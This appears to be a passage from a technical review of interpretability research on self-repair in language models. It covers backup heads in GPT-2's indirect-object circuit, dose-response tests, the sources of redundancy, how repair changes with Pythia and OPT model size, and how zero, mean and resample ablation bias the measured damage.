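In some models, each layer partly undoes the work of the previous one even without ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses cosine similarity to compare the directions in which different layers write to the residual stream. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

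Across about 100,000 tokens, neighbouring layers in five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2) had an average similarity of about −0.2, and some pairs reached −0.4. Layers further apart mostly wrote in unrelated or similar directions. A value of −0.2 is unlikely to be due to chance, because two random vectors with 4,096 dimensions would almost never have a similarity below −0.1. The pattern was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers. It developed during training, and the MLP layers seemed to do most of the correcting.

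To check that one layer was responding to the other, Patrawala and colleagues scaled a layer's output before passing it to the next layer. The next layer counteracted the output more when it was scaled up and less when it was scaled down. For every unit the previous layer had added, the next layer subtracted about one unit in some directions but added about another half unit in others. They suggest that each layer adds several possible interpretations and the next removes those that don't fit the context, though they haven't tested this directly.

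This ordinary correction can look like repair after an ablation, for the same reason that copy suppression can. If one layer adds to the margin and the next layer subtracts part of that addition, ablating the first layer also ends the subtraction. The margin falls by less than the first layer's direct contribution, and the difference counts as self-repair, although the next layer has only stopped making its correction.

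Some of the compensation may involve more than withdrawing a correction. When Patrawala and colleagues cancelled a layer's output completely, the next layer's output pointed partly in the same direction as the missing one, especially early in the network. Withdrawing a correction would not necessarily produce that, so the next layer may have supplied some of the missing information itself. But Patrawala and colleagues note that this could be a separate form of self-repair, and that cancelling a whole layer puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

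Adjacent-layer correction can't explain the backup heads in GPT-2, because GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi were the two model families without it. It also doesn't fit the clearest example of the Hydra effect, in which ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. A correction that acts mainly on the next layer should have shown up in layer 19.

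## Are backup heads idle until the main heads fail?

Wang and colleagues described the Backup Name Movers as heads that don't normally copy the right name but take over when the Name Movers fail. Gong and colleagues call such heads "dormant" and say that the failure recruits them. In October 2026, Ahmad and colleagues argued instead that the compensating components already push against the main signal in the intact model, and that ablation only releases this opposition. Copy suppression works this way, but they apply the idea to self-repair in general, including the IOI backups.

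A model's weights stay the same during an ablation, so on both accounts a backup head applies the same computation to a changed input. The accounts differ on how much the head contributes while the main heads are working, and on whether its contribution changes gradually as the main signal weakens or switches on at some point.

### Setting the main signal to a dose

An ordinary ablation compares only two states, with the signal and without it, so it can't distinguish a gradual response from a sudden one. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the signal in steps in the "core", the one or two neurons that account for about half of each model's judgement. They used the same true-or-false task as in their normalization test, on four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each true statement was paired with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted. They analysed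 only the pairs that each model judged correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs per model.

Suppose a core neuron's activation is a on the current statement and a′ on its partner. The experiment sets it to

activation at dose λ = (a + a′)/2 + λ(a − a′)/2

If the neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, a dose of +1 while the model reads the true statement leaves the activation at 6. A dose of 0 sets it to 4, halfway between the two values, so it no longer indicates which statement the model has read. A dose of −1 sets it to 2, its value on the false statement. Standard ablations also move the activation along this scale, but they don't control the dose.

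At each dose, they measured the contribution of later units, meaning single neurons or single directions in the output of a head or layer. They replaced a unit's activation with its activation on the partner statement, whose core they had set to the matching dose, and recorded how far the margin between "true" and "false" fell. A positive contribution supports the right answer and a negative one opposes it. The proposed law is a straight line:

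E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the unit's contribution at dose 0, when the core carries no information about the answer, and γ is the slope. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit a counterweight if its slope is negative, meaning it contributes more as the core's signal weakens, and a relay if its slope is positive, meaning it contributes less.

Ahmad and colleagues chose the candidate units from the weights alone, looking for units whose outputs raise or lower words such as "true", "lie" and "wrong". The core could affect 81 of these units, and 68 of those had a slope reliably different from zero. Of the 68, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays, a ratio they say is specific to how they chose the units.

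### How straight is the line?

Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to the responses at doses +1, 0 and −1, then measured the responses at +½ and −½. The typical error was 9% of a unit's range, and the lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. If a unit had stayed at its resting level until most of the signal was gone, its response at +½ would have deviated from the line, so this is evidence against a sudden switch.

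They acknowledge that the test is limited, because the new doses lie between the old ones and many smooth curves would interpolate well. A quadratic curve through the same three points had a sixth of the line's misfit, and joining neighbouring measurements with straight segments had a quarter. The curvature is slight, since allowing for it typically changed the slope by less than 3%. The responses level off beyond a dose of −1, which rules out a test outside the fitted range.

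The figure of 68 out of 81 also means less than it may seem to, because a unit counts if its slope differs from zero, even if the line fits poorly. One Mistral neuron passed although its line predicted the new doses no better than a flat average would have.

Averaging could also hide sudden switches. Each point on a line is a mean over hundreds of statements, so the line could rise smoothly even if a unit switched on abruptly in every statement, but at a different dose each time. The results rule out a common threshold for most of these units, but not a separate threshold for each statement.

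### A cold spare can follow the same line

The units that Ahmad and colleagues feature do behave as their account predicts. The fitted lines give these contributions, averaged over true and false statements:

| Featured neuron | Signal intact (+1) | Signal removed (0) | Signal reversed (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | −0.05 | −0.02 | +0.02 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.94 | −0.22 | +0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −2.95 | −1.79 | −0.63 |
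| Mistral-7B | −0.79 | −0.39 | +0.01 |

With the core's signal removed, all four neurons still oppose the right answer, only less than before. None of them takes over the core's work. But these four are among the best-fitting counterweights, and a negative slope doesn't show that a unit opposes the answer in the intact model. Several kinds of unit can have one:

| Hypothetical unit | Signal intact | Signal removed | Slope |
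|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressor that relaxes | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Cold spare | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Hot spare that also does more after a failure | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Hot spare with a constant contribution | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first three have the same slope and differ only in what they contribute while the signal is intact. A researcher needs to measure both that contribution and the slope to tell a suppressor from a cold spare.

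The imaginary model that Gong and colleagues use to define a perfectly dormant backup makes the same point. A primary signal q is 1 when the main heads work and 0 when they fail, and the model adds an answer of strength

q + (1 − q)b

where b is the backup's activation, equal to 1. Removing the backup from the intact model changes nothing, because 1 − q is zero. If q can take values between 0 and 1, the backup's contribution is 1 − q, which is a straight line with a slope of −1. A perfectly dormant backup can therefore obey Ahmad and colleagues' law exactly. The law conflicts with a backup that switches on suddenly, but not with one that contributes nothing until the signal starts to weaken.

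### The dose test on the IOI heads

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-2 small with 300 pairs of IOI prompts. The prompts in each pair were the same sentence with the names swapped. The core consisted of two of the three Name Movers, 9.6 and 9.9. At dose 0, each head's output was halfway between its outputs on the two prompts, so it favoured neither name.

Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so only heads in layers 10 and 11 can respond to a change in heads 9.6 and 9.9. Ahmad and colleagues tested ten of these, and seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. For this test, they also required that a head's response not be mainly curved.

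Head 10.7, a Negative Name Mover that works by copy suppression, has a slope of −0.89, which is 71% of the combined slope of the seven heads. Four of the seven are documented backups, and together they account for 20%. The strongest support for the release account therefore comes from a head that researchers already knew was a suppressor.

Another of the seven is the third Name Mover, 10.0. It copies the right name in the intact model, but it counts as a counterweight because its contribution rises slightly when the other two Name Movers lose their signal. "Counterweight" therefore means only that a head's contribution moves in the opposite direction to the core's signal, not that the head opposes the right answer.

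The other Negative Name Mover, 11.10, had a curved response. It seems to receive the core's signal largely through 10.7. When Ahmad and colleagues set 10.7 to the same dose as the core, 11.10 responded linearly, with a slope nearly four times as steep, so compensation by 10.7 had been masking the response of 11.10.

The count of seven depends on how the data is analysed. Under the reference convention used for the larger models, all ten heads pass. If the intact run is left out of the fit, two of the later heads stop passing and 8.10 starts to pass, even though 8.10 comes before the Name Movers and so its output can't respond to them.

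Ahmad and colleagues also list head 11.6 as a Backup Name Mover and attribute the roles to Wang and colleagues. That attribution is wrong for 11.6, which is neither one of Wang's eight backups nor part of the published circuit. The head may well be a backup, though, since it is one of the two new candidates that Gong and colleagues found. Of the nine tested heads that do belong to the circuit, six follow the law.

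The weights give some evidence that the connections are in place before any failure. Across the ten heads, the slope was steeper where the Name Movers' outputs aligned more closely with what a later head's query reads (a rank correlation of 0.82). The keys and values showed no such relation. Because the query determines where a head attends, this fits the view that Name Movers influence later heads' attention. A backup that was idle in the intact model would need such a connection too, so the alignment doesn't favour either account.

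### How active are the backups before a failure?

Gong and colleagues found that, before any failure, the eight documented backups already supply 0.57 logits, or 22% of the margin, so "dormant" doesn't describe them well. Most of them also attend to the right name at the end of the sentence in the intact model. The eight give it 0.19 of their attention, compared with 0.03 for other heads.

Their response is also gradual. Gong and colleagues scaled down the outputs of all three Name Movers in steps and measured two averages over the eight backups:

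| Name Mover output removed | Margin | Size of backup's output, relative to intact | Damage from removing one backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.58 | 1.000 | 0.047 |
| 25% | 2.50 | 1.038 | 0.062 |
| 50% | 2.44 | 1.077 | 0.076 |
| 75% | 2.40 | 1.114 | 0.090 |
| 100% | 2.36 | 1.150 | 0.104 |

Both columns for the backups rise in nearly equal steps. A straight line from the first row to the last gives damage of 0.0755 at the halfway point, close to the measured value of 0.076. The outputs of random heads grew by less than 1%, and removing those heads did no more damage than before. The results from the study that describes the backups as dormant therefore support the other study's view that they respond gradually.

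These experiments also allow a rough estimate of how much of the backups' later support was there from the start:

- By direct contribution, it is 0.57 out of 1.68, or 34%.
- By the damage from removing one backup, it is 0.047 out of 0.104, or 45%.
- With the Name Movers gone, removing all eight backups costs a further 1.02 logits, while holding them at their intact outputs costs 0.57. The intact outputs therefore still supply about 0.45, or 44%.

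The third estimate ignores changes elsewhere in the network, but the three estimates are close enough to suggest that between a third and a half of the eight heads' combined support is present before the main heads fail, and that the rest appears only afterward.

The loss of 0.57 from holding the backups at their intact outputs shows that their response matters to the answer. The responses of other heads also matter. Holding random sets of eight heads at their intact outputs caused an average loss of 0.27, with a standard deviation of 0.37. The loss was 1.36 for the eight heads that a gradient-based method had ranked highest, none of which was a documented backup.

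The freezing experiment also can't distinguish between the two accounts. Holding a head at its intact output lowers the margin whether the head is a cold spare that would have started to help or a suppressor that would have stopped doing harm.

### Heads that cannot respond

Knocking out a head can change the outputs only of heads in later layers. The Name Movers are in layers 9 and 10, and two of the documented backups, 9.0 and 9.7, are also in layer 9, so the knockout doesn't change their outputs. Their measured effects can change only because the final normalization or later components process those outputs differently. Neither head can therefore be idle at first and start doing something new when the Name Movers are knocked out.

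Heads 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10 can respond to 9.6 and 9.9 but not to 10.0, because it is in the same layer. Only 11.2 and 11.9 can respond to all three Name Movers.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing backup head 9.0, 10.1 or 10.10 does about the same damage with or without the Name Movers. The changes in damage for all eight backups add up to 1.06, and heads 11.2 and 10.2 account for 81% of that.

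Head 10.7 went from lowering the margin by 1.25 to raising it by 0.27, a change of 1.52, which is more than the eight backups' combined change. The effects of different heads overlap, so these sums are only a guide to their relative size.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues reason that if heads 10.1, 10.10 and 9.0 did the same job as the Name Movers, removing the Name Movers should have made them matter more. That would follow if any one head were enough to produce the answer. But if a backup head is always active and its contribution simply adds to the others', it should have the same effect whether or not the others are working.

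### Comparing the results head by head

The table shows the damage from removing each head before and after the loss of the Name Movers, the head's slope in the dose experiment, and the results that Gong and colleagues report for individual heads. They report most of their results only for the eight heads as a group.

| Head | Vaidyanathan and colleagues: damage, before → after | Ahmad and colleagues: slope | Gong and colleagues | Comparison |
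|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | −0.02 → −0.02 | Could not respond | Group only | Agree: no response |
| 9.7 | 0.34 → 0.36 | Could not respond | Group only | Agree: little or no response |
| 10.1 | 0.11 → 0.13 | −0.004, no clear slope | Group only | Agree: little response |
| 10.2 | 0.05 → 0.31 | −0.084 | Group only | Agree: responds |
| 10.6 | 0.18 → 0.27 | −0.012, no clear slope | Direct contribution 0.07 → 0.21 | Conflict |
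| 10.10 | 0.11 → 0.10 | −0.018 | Group only | Minor conflict |
| 11.2 | −0.36 → 0.24 | −0.127 | Group only | Agree: responds most |
| 11.9 | 0.05 → 0.11 | −0.018 | Group only | Agree: small response |
| 11.6 (not on Wang's list) | Not listed | −0.058 | New candidate backup | Agree: probably a backup |

The two results for head 10.10 differ mostly in statistical significance, since both values are close to zero. Ahmad and colleagues found a slope just large enough to pass their test, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a change too small to distinguish from zero.

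The discrepancy is more serious for head 10.6. Its slope is −0.012, with a standard error of 0.007, so removing the core's signal should raise its contribution by about 0.03 at most. But Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured a rise of 0.10, and Gong and colleagues measured 0.14. The slopes for 10.2 and 11.2 also imply smaller changes than Vaidyanathan and colleagues found, but the gap is proportionally wider for 10.6.

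The choice of core is unlikely to explain the difference. Ahmad and colleagues left out 10.0, but 10.6 can't respond to 10.0. The replacement value is a likelier reason. At dose 0, the two Name Movers still write both names, in a balanced mix. Gong and colleagues replaced their outputs with zeros, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced them with outputs from a sentence about other people, so neither name was in the replacement outputs. If 10.6 responds to whether earlier heads have written the name at all, and not to which name is ahead, it would react to those ablations and hardly at all to the dose. Measuring 10.6 while scaling the Name Movers' outputs down to zero would test this.

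The findings also seem to conflict over the heads that barely respond. Gong and colleagues ranked 141 heads by the proportional growth in their effect, and all eight documented backups, including 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10, came in the top 20. But they measured the effect on the whole output distribution, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured only the margin between two names. A head that raises both names' scores equally can gain influence over the output without changing that margin.

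### Which heads are hot or cold spares?

On this evidence, the eight documented backups and 11.6 fall into several groups:

- Heads 10.1 and 10.10 are hot spares, though small ones. They attend to the right name and copy it, and removing either costs about 0.1 logits whether or not the Name Movers are working.
- Head 10.6 is a hot spare that also does more after a failure. About two thirds of its later effect on the margin is present in the intact model by Vaidyanathan and colleagues' measure, but only a third by Gong and colleagues'.
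- Head 10.2 comes closest to a cold spare on Wang's list, and 11.9 shows the same pattern more weakly. Neither is idle, however. Both attend to the two names equally and copy both, so their work largely cancels in the margin.
- Head 11.6 is probably a cold spare. It contributes little in the intact model, and it has the fourth-steepest slope of the ten heads in the dose test. Separate figures for its contribution before and after the knockout would settle this.
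- Head 11.2 is neither, because its response is part release and part new support.
- Head 9.7 is neither. Removing it costs more than removing Name Mover 9.9 (0.34 against 0.29), but it attends to the second "John" and seems to do a different job.
- Head 9.0 attends and copies like a Name Mover, but removing it doesn't lower the margin in either condition. It is too weak to count as a spare on this measure.

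At most three of these nine heads fit the idea that a backup head does almost nothing until the main heads fail, and two of those three are visibly active in the intact model. The release account fits head 10.7 best and 11.2 partly, but it doesn't explain why 10.2 ends up supporting the answer after starting near zero.

All these labels describe averages over many prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, the effect of restoring only that head varied between prompts by more than its average size. The same head could therefore be a hot spare on one prompt and a cold spare on another.

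## Where does redundancy come from, and does it grow with model size?

Researchers don't know why models can compensate for missing parts. Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, but models trained without dropout compensate too. Several heads may learn the same function during training, or later heads may learn to correct an answer that earlier ones make too strong. In the most direct comparison across model sizes, larger models compensated for less of the damage.

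### Dropout

The guess is plausible because a network that relies on a single part fails whenever dropout switches that part off, so training should favour having more than one part that can do the same job. Suppose dropout disables each head in 10% of training steps. If a model copies the right name with one head, the copying fails in 10% of steps. If either of two heads is enough and dropout disables them independently, it fails in 1%.

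*Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-2 with 10% dropout. Dropout rarely disables a whole head, because it randomly zeroes individual numbers inside the network. But OpenAI also applied it to GPT-2's attention weights. A Name Mover puts most of its attention on "Mary", so losing that one weight would largely stop it from copying the name.

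Redundancy can develop without dropout. McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect in a model trained without any form of dropout, and Singh and colleagues found redundant induction heads in a small model trained without it. Dropout could still have strengthened the backups in GPT-2, but no published experiment appears to have tested this by training matched models with and without dropout and comparing how well they compensate for ablations.

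Liu and colleagues came closest to testing whether dropout causes self-repair. They trained versions of BERT and two Pythia models with dropout rates of 0%, 10% and 30%. They measured language ability in all of them and tested how easily they could edit facts stored in BERT, but they did not ablate heads. The models trained without dropout predicted text better. One of two editing methods also worked better on BERT without dropout, while the other showed no clear difference. Liu and colleagues suggest that dropout makes a model store several independent copies of a fact, but they did not look for these copies. They released their models, so other researchers could use them to test self-repair directly.

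Dropout might even reduce one source of compensation. Patrawala and colleagues tentatively link it to the absence of adjacent-layer correction in GPT-2 and Phi.

McGrath and colleagues point out that protection against missing layers looks like a waste of parameters, since a model never loses a layer in normal use. They conjecture that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, may occasionally break a component during training, which would give an advantage to networks that can cope with this "natural dropout". They also mention superposition, in which a network packs many features into the same dimensions, as an alternative explanation.

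### Several heads learn the same function

Gradient descent adjusts all the heads at once to reduce the model's error, so several can learn the same useful function. Redundancy may therefore arise without serving a protective purpose.

Singh and colleagues tested what the extra heads add by retraining their model with only one of its eight second-layer heads active throughout training. They did this for each head, always from the same initial weights. Each retrained model learned the task almost perfectly, but more slowly than the full model. The extra heads therefore seem to speed up learning, even though the finished model doesn't need them.

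The head that learned fastest alone also became the strongest in the full model, which suggests that a head's strength depends on how quickly it learns to reduce the error compared with the other heads. But the second head to emerge in the full model was the third slowest alone, so the heads also seem to affect each other's learning.

A function can also be concentrated mostly in one head. In a two-layer model with four heads per layer, *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) found that one first-layer head was mainly responsible for attending to the previous token, while several second-layer heads shared induction.

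Redundancy also depends on the number of heads. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) trained small models to sort. When layers had three heads or fewer, a model needed every head in any attention layer it used. With four or eight heads, removable heads became more common. Each head was smaller when a layer had more of them, so spare heads can appear even if the layer doesn't get wider.

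Heads that look redundant on one task may do different things on other text. Wang and colleagues doubt that training would favour perfectly redundant parts, but they expect to see more redundancy when researchers study only a narrow part of a model's behaviour. Rushing and Nanda report that the Backup Name Movers sometimes copy names on ordinary text with the other heads intact. These heads may therefore be "backups" only on IOI prompts.

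In another experiment, Rushing and Nanda gave the backups the residual stream that the Name Movers normally read, and the backups began to copy names. Both groups seem to respond to the same signal. The evidence is limited because the swap also removes everything the layers in between wrote, making it a large ablation.

Rushing and Nanda also tested some heads by adding each head's output to its own input. Head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium then contributed less, which would be expected if its output also signalled that the task was done. Other heads contributed more, so this explanation can't hold for every head.

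### Repeated evidence in the training text

*Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych, 2026) traces redundancy to the structure of text. A document's topic influences many of its passages, and each passage gives separate evidence about the topic. If different components learn to use evidence from different passages, the model has several estimates of the topic, and one can replace another.

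Rohweder and colleagues trained ten pairs of small transformers on artificial sequences. In one version of the data, a hidden variable influenced the whole sequence, so earlier segments helped to predict later tokens. The other version had similar surface statistics but no such variable. They then zeroed one head at a time and measured how much support for the right token rose in later layers. The rise was substantial in models trained on the first version and near zero in the others. When they removed whole layers, the difference was weaker and not significant after correction for multiple tests.

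In a larger experiment with 17-million-parameter models, compensation appeared when the training text came from a grammar with nested structure, but not when each token depended only on the few tokens before it. The effect was stronger than in OLMo-1B, a model trained on natural text.

The results show that the training data matters, but they don't establish that it creates backup heads. A model trained on data without a sequence-wide variable doesn't need heads that gather evidence across segments, so ablating one of its heads may leave less to compensate for. The scores do not adjust for how much each ablated head contributed, and they do not distinguish a backup head that takes over from a suppressing head that suppresses less.

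Rohweder and colleagues also offer a proof that removing one specialised unit does not reduce average support for the right token. They assume that the unit's output averages about zero once the other components' outputs are known, which is close to assuming the redundancy they are trying to explain.

### Suppression that corrects an overshoot

Gupta and colleagues propose a different origin for the part of self-repair that comes from copy suppression. They tracked the IOI margin across layers with the "logit lens", which applies a model's final normalization and unembedding to the residual stream after each layer. In the four smaller Pythia models they studied, the average margin rose above its final value and then fell. In Pythia-6.9B and Pythia-12B, it was highest at the output.

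They call the early excess an overshoot and suggest that smaller models develop suppression to correct it. If so, this part of self-repair is a by-product of that correction.

Gupta and colleagues tested whether the overshoot develops together with the standing suppression, which is how much the copy-suppression heads lower the margin in the intact model. They measured both at ten points during training in each of four Pythia models, with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The two broadly followed the same course. In some periods both grew, in others both levelled off or declined, and sometimes both stayed weak.

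These results fit the hypothesis, but they are observational. Some other change during training, such as the model's growing skill at the task, might drive both quantities. A stronger test would prevent the overshoot during training and check whether suppression still develops.

The overshoot also depends on the measure. When Gupta and colleagues compared the right name with the average of all other tokens instead of with the wrong name, the average score peaked at the final layer in all six models. The early answer is therefore too strong only relative to the other name in the sentence.

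### Repair in larger Pythia models

The six Pythia models were trained on the same data in the same order, which makes them well suited to comparing sizes. Ablating the ten strongest retrieval heads removes 1.3 to 3.7 logits of direct contribution, depending on the model, so Gupta and colleagues compared the models at the point where ablation had removed 0.5 logits from each. They found this point by interpolating between steps of each model's ablation curve.

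| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution removed | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Restored by the rest of the network | About 0.55 | About 0.12 |
| Lost from the margin | About −0.05 | About 0.38 |
| Standing suppression | 1.1 (25% of the margin) | 0.2 (5% of the margin) |

Pythia-410M ended up with a slightly larger margin than before the removal, while Pythia-12B's margin fell by about three quarters of the removed contribution. Part of the reason is that Pythia-12B has less suppression to release. The release of suppression alone made up for about 73% of the removed contribution in Pythia-410M, but only just over 10% in Pythia-12B.

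The experiment that removed about 0.8 logits from Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B also covered four larger models, which shows where along the range repair declines. The last column is the share of the removed contribution that the network restored, including repair by MLP layers and normalization:

| Model | Removed | Suppression release | Net change in other heads | Lost from the margin | Share restored |
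|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.797 | 0.583 | 0.171 | −0.067 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.795 | −0.045 | 1.106 | −0.226 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.756 | 0.003 | 0.754 | −0.027 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.888 | 0.167 | 0.093 | 0.476 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.829 | 0.106 | 0.068 | 0.561 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.851 | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.581 | 32% |

Most of the decline comes between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, where the net response of the other heads fell from 0.754 to 0.093. Weaker suppression can't explain the decline there, because suppression release was larger in the 2.8B model than in the 1.4B model. The total number of heads also rises from 384 to 1,024 between these two models, so the cause could be their shape as well as their size.

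Backup heads still compensate in the larger models. When Gupta and colleagues held the main responding heads at their outputs from the intact model, the margin fell by a further 0.84 logits in Pythia-2.8B and 0.30 in Pythia-12B, although the net change in the other heads of Pythia-12B had been only 0.07. They suggest that helpful and harmful changes in different heads may cancel out in the larger models, but they have not tested this.

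The larger models also have more retrieval heads, but the share of heads that do retrieval stays about the same. Gupta and colleagues counted 98 retrieval heads among the 384 heads in Pythia-410M and 389 among the 1,440 in Pythia-12B, about a quarter in each. The number of heads that supplied 90% of the positive response to the ablation rose from 9 to 34, about 2% of the total in both models.

### OPT and compressed models

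Gupta and colleagues repeated part of the comparison in four models from Meta's OPT family, again removing 0.5 logits. The amount still missing after suppression release rose with model size, from OPT-125M to OPT-6.7B. In OPT-6.7B, it slightly exceeded 0.5 logits, so the suppressors were suppressing slightly more than before the removal. This supports the finding that suppression release shrinks with size, but it doesn't measure the final loss, because backup heads and normalization can still compensate.

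A test with compressed weights does measure the final loss. Gupta and colleagues repeated their 4-bit experiment across model sizes, with better settings, and compared the fall in the margin with the contribution the retrieval heads had lost. The fall was 55% of the lost contribution in Pythia-410M and 91% in Pythia-12B, though the percentage did not rise steadily between those sizes. In OPT, it was 41% in the smallest model and 98% in the largest.

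Removing half of the heads in each Pythia model produced a less consistent trend. Repair declined with model size when the removed set included many of the strongest retrieval heads, but showed no steady trend when the set was random.

### Does less repair mean less redundancy?

All of these size comparisons use IOI prompts and models with at most 12 billion parameters. They also include only one trained model of each size, so the error bars show variation between prompts but not between training runs.

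Results from other models of similar size don't settle the question. McGrath and colleagues' estimate of 70% for a 7-billion-parameter model is well above the 32% for Pythia-6.9B, but they used factual prompts and removed whole layers. Gupta and colleagues also found self-repair in Llama 3.1 8B, but didn't compare it with other sizes of Llama. There appear to be no published measurements of how repair changes with size beyond 12 billion parameters.

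Net repair also misses some kinds of redundancy. A hot spare that contributes the same amount before and after an ablation doesn't increase net repair, however useful it is. A larger model could therefore have more spare heads and still show less net repair.

Other work suggests, on different grounds, that redundancy grows with model size. Rohweder and colleagues argue that scaling up models reinforces redundancy, though they compared types of training data, not model sizes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) states that the number of valid explanations of a network, including different circuits that perfectly reproduce its behaviour, grows dramatically with model size. This number can grow even if net repair declines, because a larger model has more combinations of parts that could each produce the behaviour.

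## How does the replacement value bias an ablation?

Ablating a head means replacing its output with something else, and the measured damage depends on the replacement. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, ablated each attention head and MLP layer of GPT-2 small on the IOI task. For the median component, replacing the output with zeros did about nine times as much damage as replacing it with the least harmful constant they could find. Both replacements remove all the information the output carried about the prompt, so the extra damage must come from the zeros themselves.

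### What each replacement inserts

Zero is a normal output for some components but far from normal for others. If a head always writes values near 5 in some direction, replacing them with zero gives later layers an input unlike any they received in training. Li and Janson argue that zero ablation should disrupt a model less if it was trained with dropout, because it has learned to treat a zero as a missing value, though they also expect dropout to make the model more redundant. Dropout probably helps little in GPT-2, because it seldom zeroed a whole head during training.

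Mean ablation keeps the component's average contribution, but that average can be a value that no input produces. For example, if a head writes "Mary" on half of the prompts and "John" on the other half, its average output is an equal mix of the two, which it may never write on any prompt.

An average can also leak information about the prompt. IOI prompts differ in length, and only the longest ones reach the last token positions. Averaging separately at each position would make the value at the final position the longest prompt's own output. Li and Janson avoided this by pooling the later positions.

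Resample ablation replaces a head's output with the output it produces on another prompt, so it can insert the wrong answer. In *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate behaviour in models, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) cite the usual argument for using such values, which is that the component only takes values it could actually have. They also fix which second prompt goes with each original, because that choice largely defines the task. If the second prompt replaces one name with a random name, the experiment tests how the model picks the right name over a random one, which is not quite the same as testing how it finds the indirect object.

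Li and Janson are more skeptical of realistic replacement values. A neuron's value can often be worked out from the other neurons in its layer, so almost any replacement creates a combination of values that never occurs naturally, even if each value is normal by itself. They add that an unusual combination does no harm if later layers treat the new value like the old one.

### Information removed and misleading information added

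Li and Janson divide the damage from an ablation into "deletion", the harm from losing information about the prompt, and "spoofing", the harm from what the replacement adds. Spoofing occurs when the model processes the prompt as if it were a different one, or when the replacement value is inconsistent with the network's other activations.

They illustrate the difference with a classifier that depends entirely on one component to choose between two labels. Without that component's information, a sensible classifier would give each label a probability of 50%. If a researcher instead inserts the component's output from an input with the other label, the classifier becomes certain of the wrong label. Under the usual loss function, the 50% prediction has a modest loss, while the certain but wrong prediction has an infinite loss.

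The two kinds of damage can change which head looks more important. Suppose "Mary" and "John" are each the right answer on half the prompts, and the intact model's margin is always 4.

Head A writes +1 when the right answer is "Mary" and −1 when it is "John". Replacing this output with 0 reduces the margin to 2, and no other constant does better on average. Replacing it with the wrong sign makes later heads act on the wrong name too, which reduces the margin to −2.

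Head B carries no information about the answer. Its output is 4 in some sentence templates and 6 in others, equally often, and later layers work normally with either value. Mean ablation replaces the output with 5, a value that never occurs, and the margin falls to 2. Zero ablation replaces it with 0, and the margin falls to 0.

| Replacement | Damage, head A | Damage, head B | Looks more important |
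|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2 | 4 | Head B |
| Mean (0 for A, 5 for B) | 2 | 2 | Neither |
| Resample, averaged over draws | 3 | 0 | Head A |
| Best constant (0 for A, 4 or 6 for B) | 2 | 0 | Head A |

The last row shows the damage from lost information alone. Any damage beyond that amount comes from the replacement value: 4 for head B under zero ablation, 2 for head B under mean ablation, and 1 for head A under resampling. Half the resampled values for head A happen to be right and cause no damage, while the other half each cause damage of 6.

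Resampling does more damage than mean ablation here only because the later heads make a wrong signal worse. If the margin were a linear function of head A's output, a wrong sign would lower it by 4 and the average drop would be 2, the same as with mean ablation. A measure that penalizes confident mistakes, such as KL divergence, can still show a difference even if the logits respond linearly.

### Which way each method errs

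Whether the damage of 4 for head B is an error depends on what the researcher wants to know. Head B carries no information about which name is right, but the model fails without its signal. Mean ablation and resampling understate the importance of any head that contributes the same useful amount on every prompt, because they leave that amount in place, while zero ablation removes it.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found a case of this in a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. At each position, the program outputs the share of earlier characters that are "x". One connection in the model carries only the token positions, which are the same for every input, so replacing its signal with the signal from another input changes nothing. Replacing the signal with zeros breaks the program, so the connection counts as part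 of the circuit only under this second test.

An earlier study graded three automatic search methods against the circuit defined by zero ablation, although the methods used resampling or approximations of resampling. All three seemed to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on single connections, then graded all three against the circuit defined by resampling. All three recovered it perfectly.

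For IOI, Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include whatever determines that a name comes next, and mean ablation if the researcher takes that as given. The choice of prompts to average over also matters, because the mean preserves whatever those prompts have in common. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) found that, in models trained to have few connections, patching in activations from a second prompt made good scores easy to get but led to unsatisfying circuits, while mean ablation gave much more complete ones. The paper used mean ablation despite published objections that it can put the model in an unfamiliar state, can affect performance unpredictably, and removes variation the model may need.

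All of these methods can also overstate a head's importance if the replacement disrupts later layers in ways unrelated to the head's own function. The risk is greatest when the replacement is far from the original value and the later layers respond nonlinearly. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured a form of this effect and found that the interaction between a patched head and its surroundings grew with the distance between the original and replacement values.

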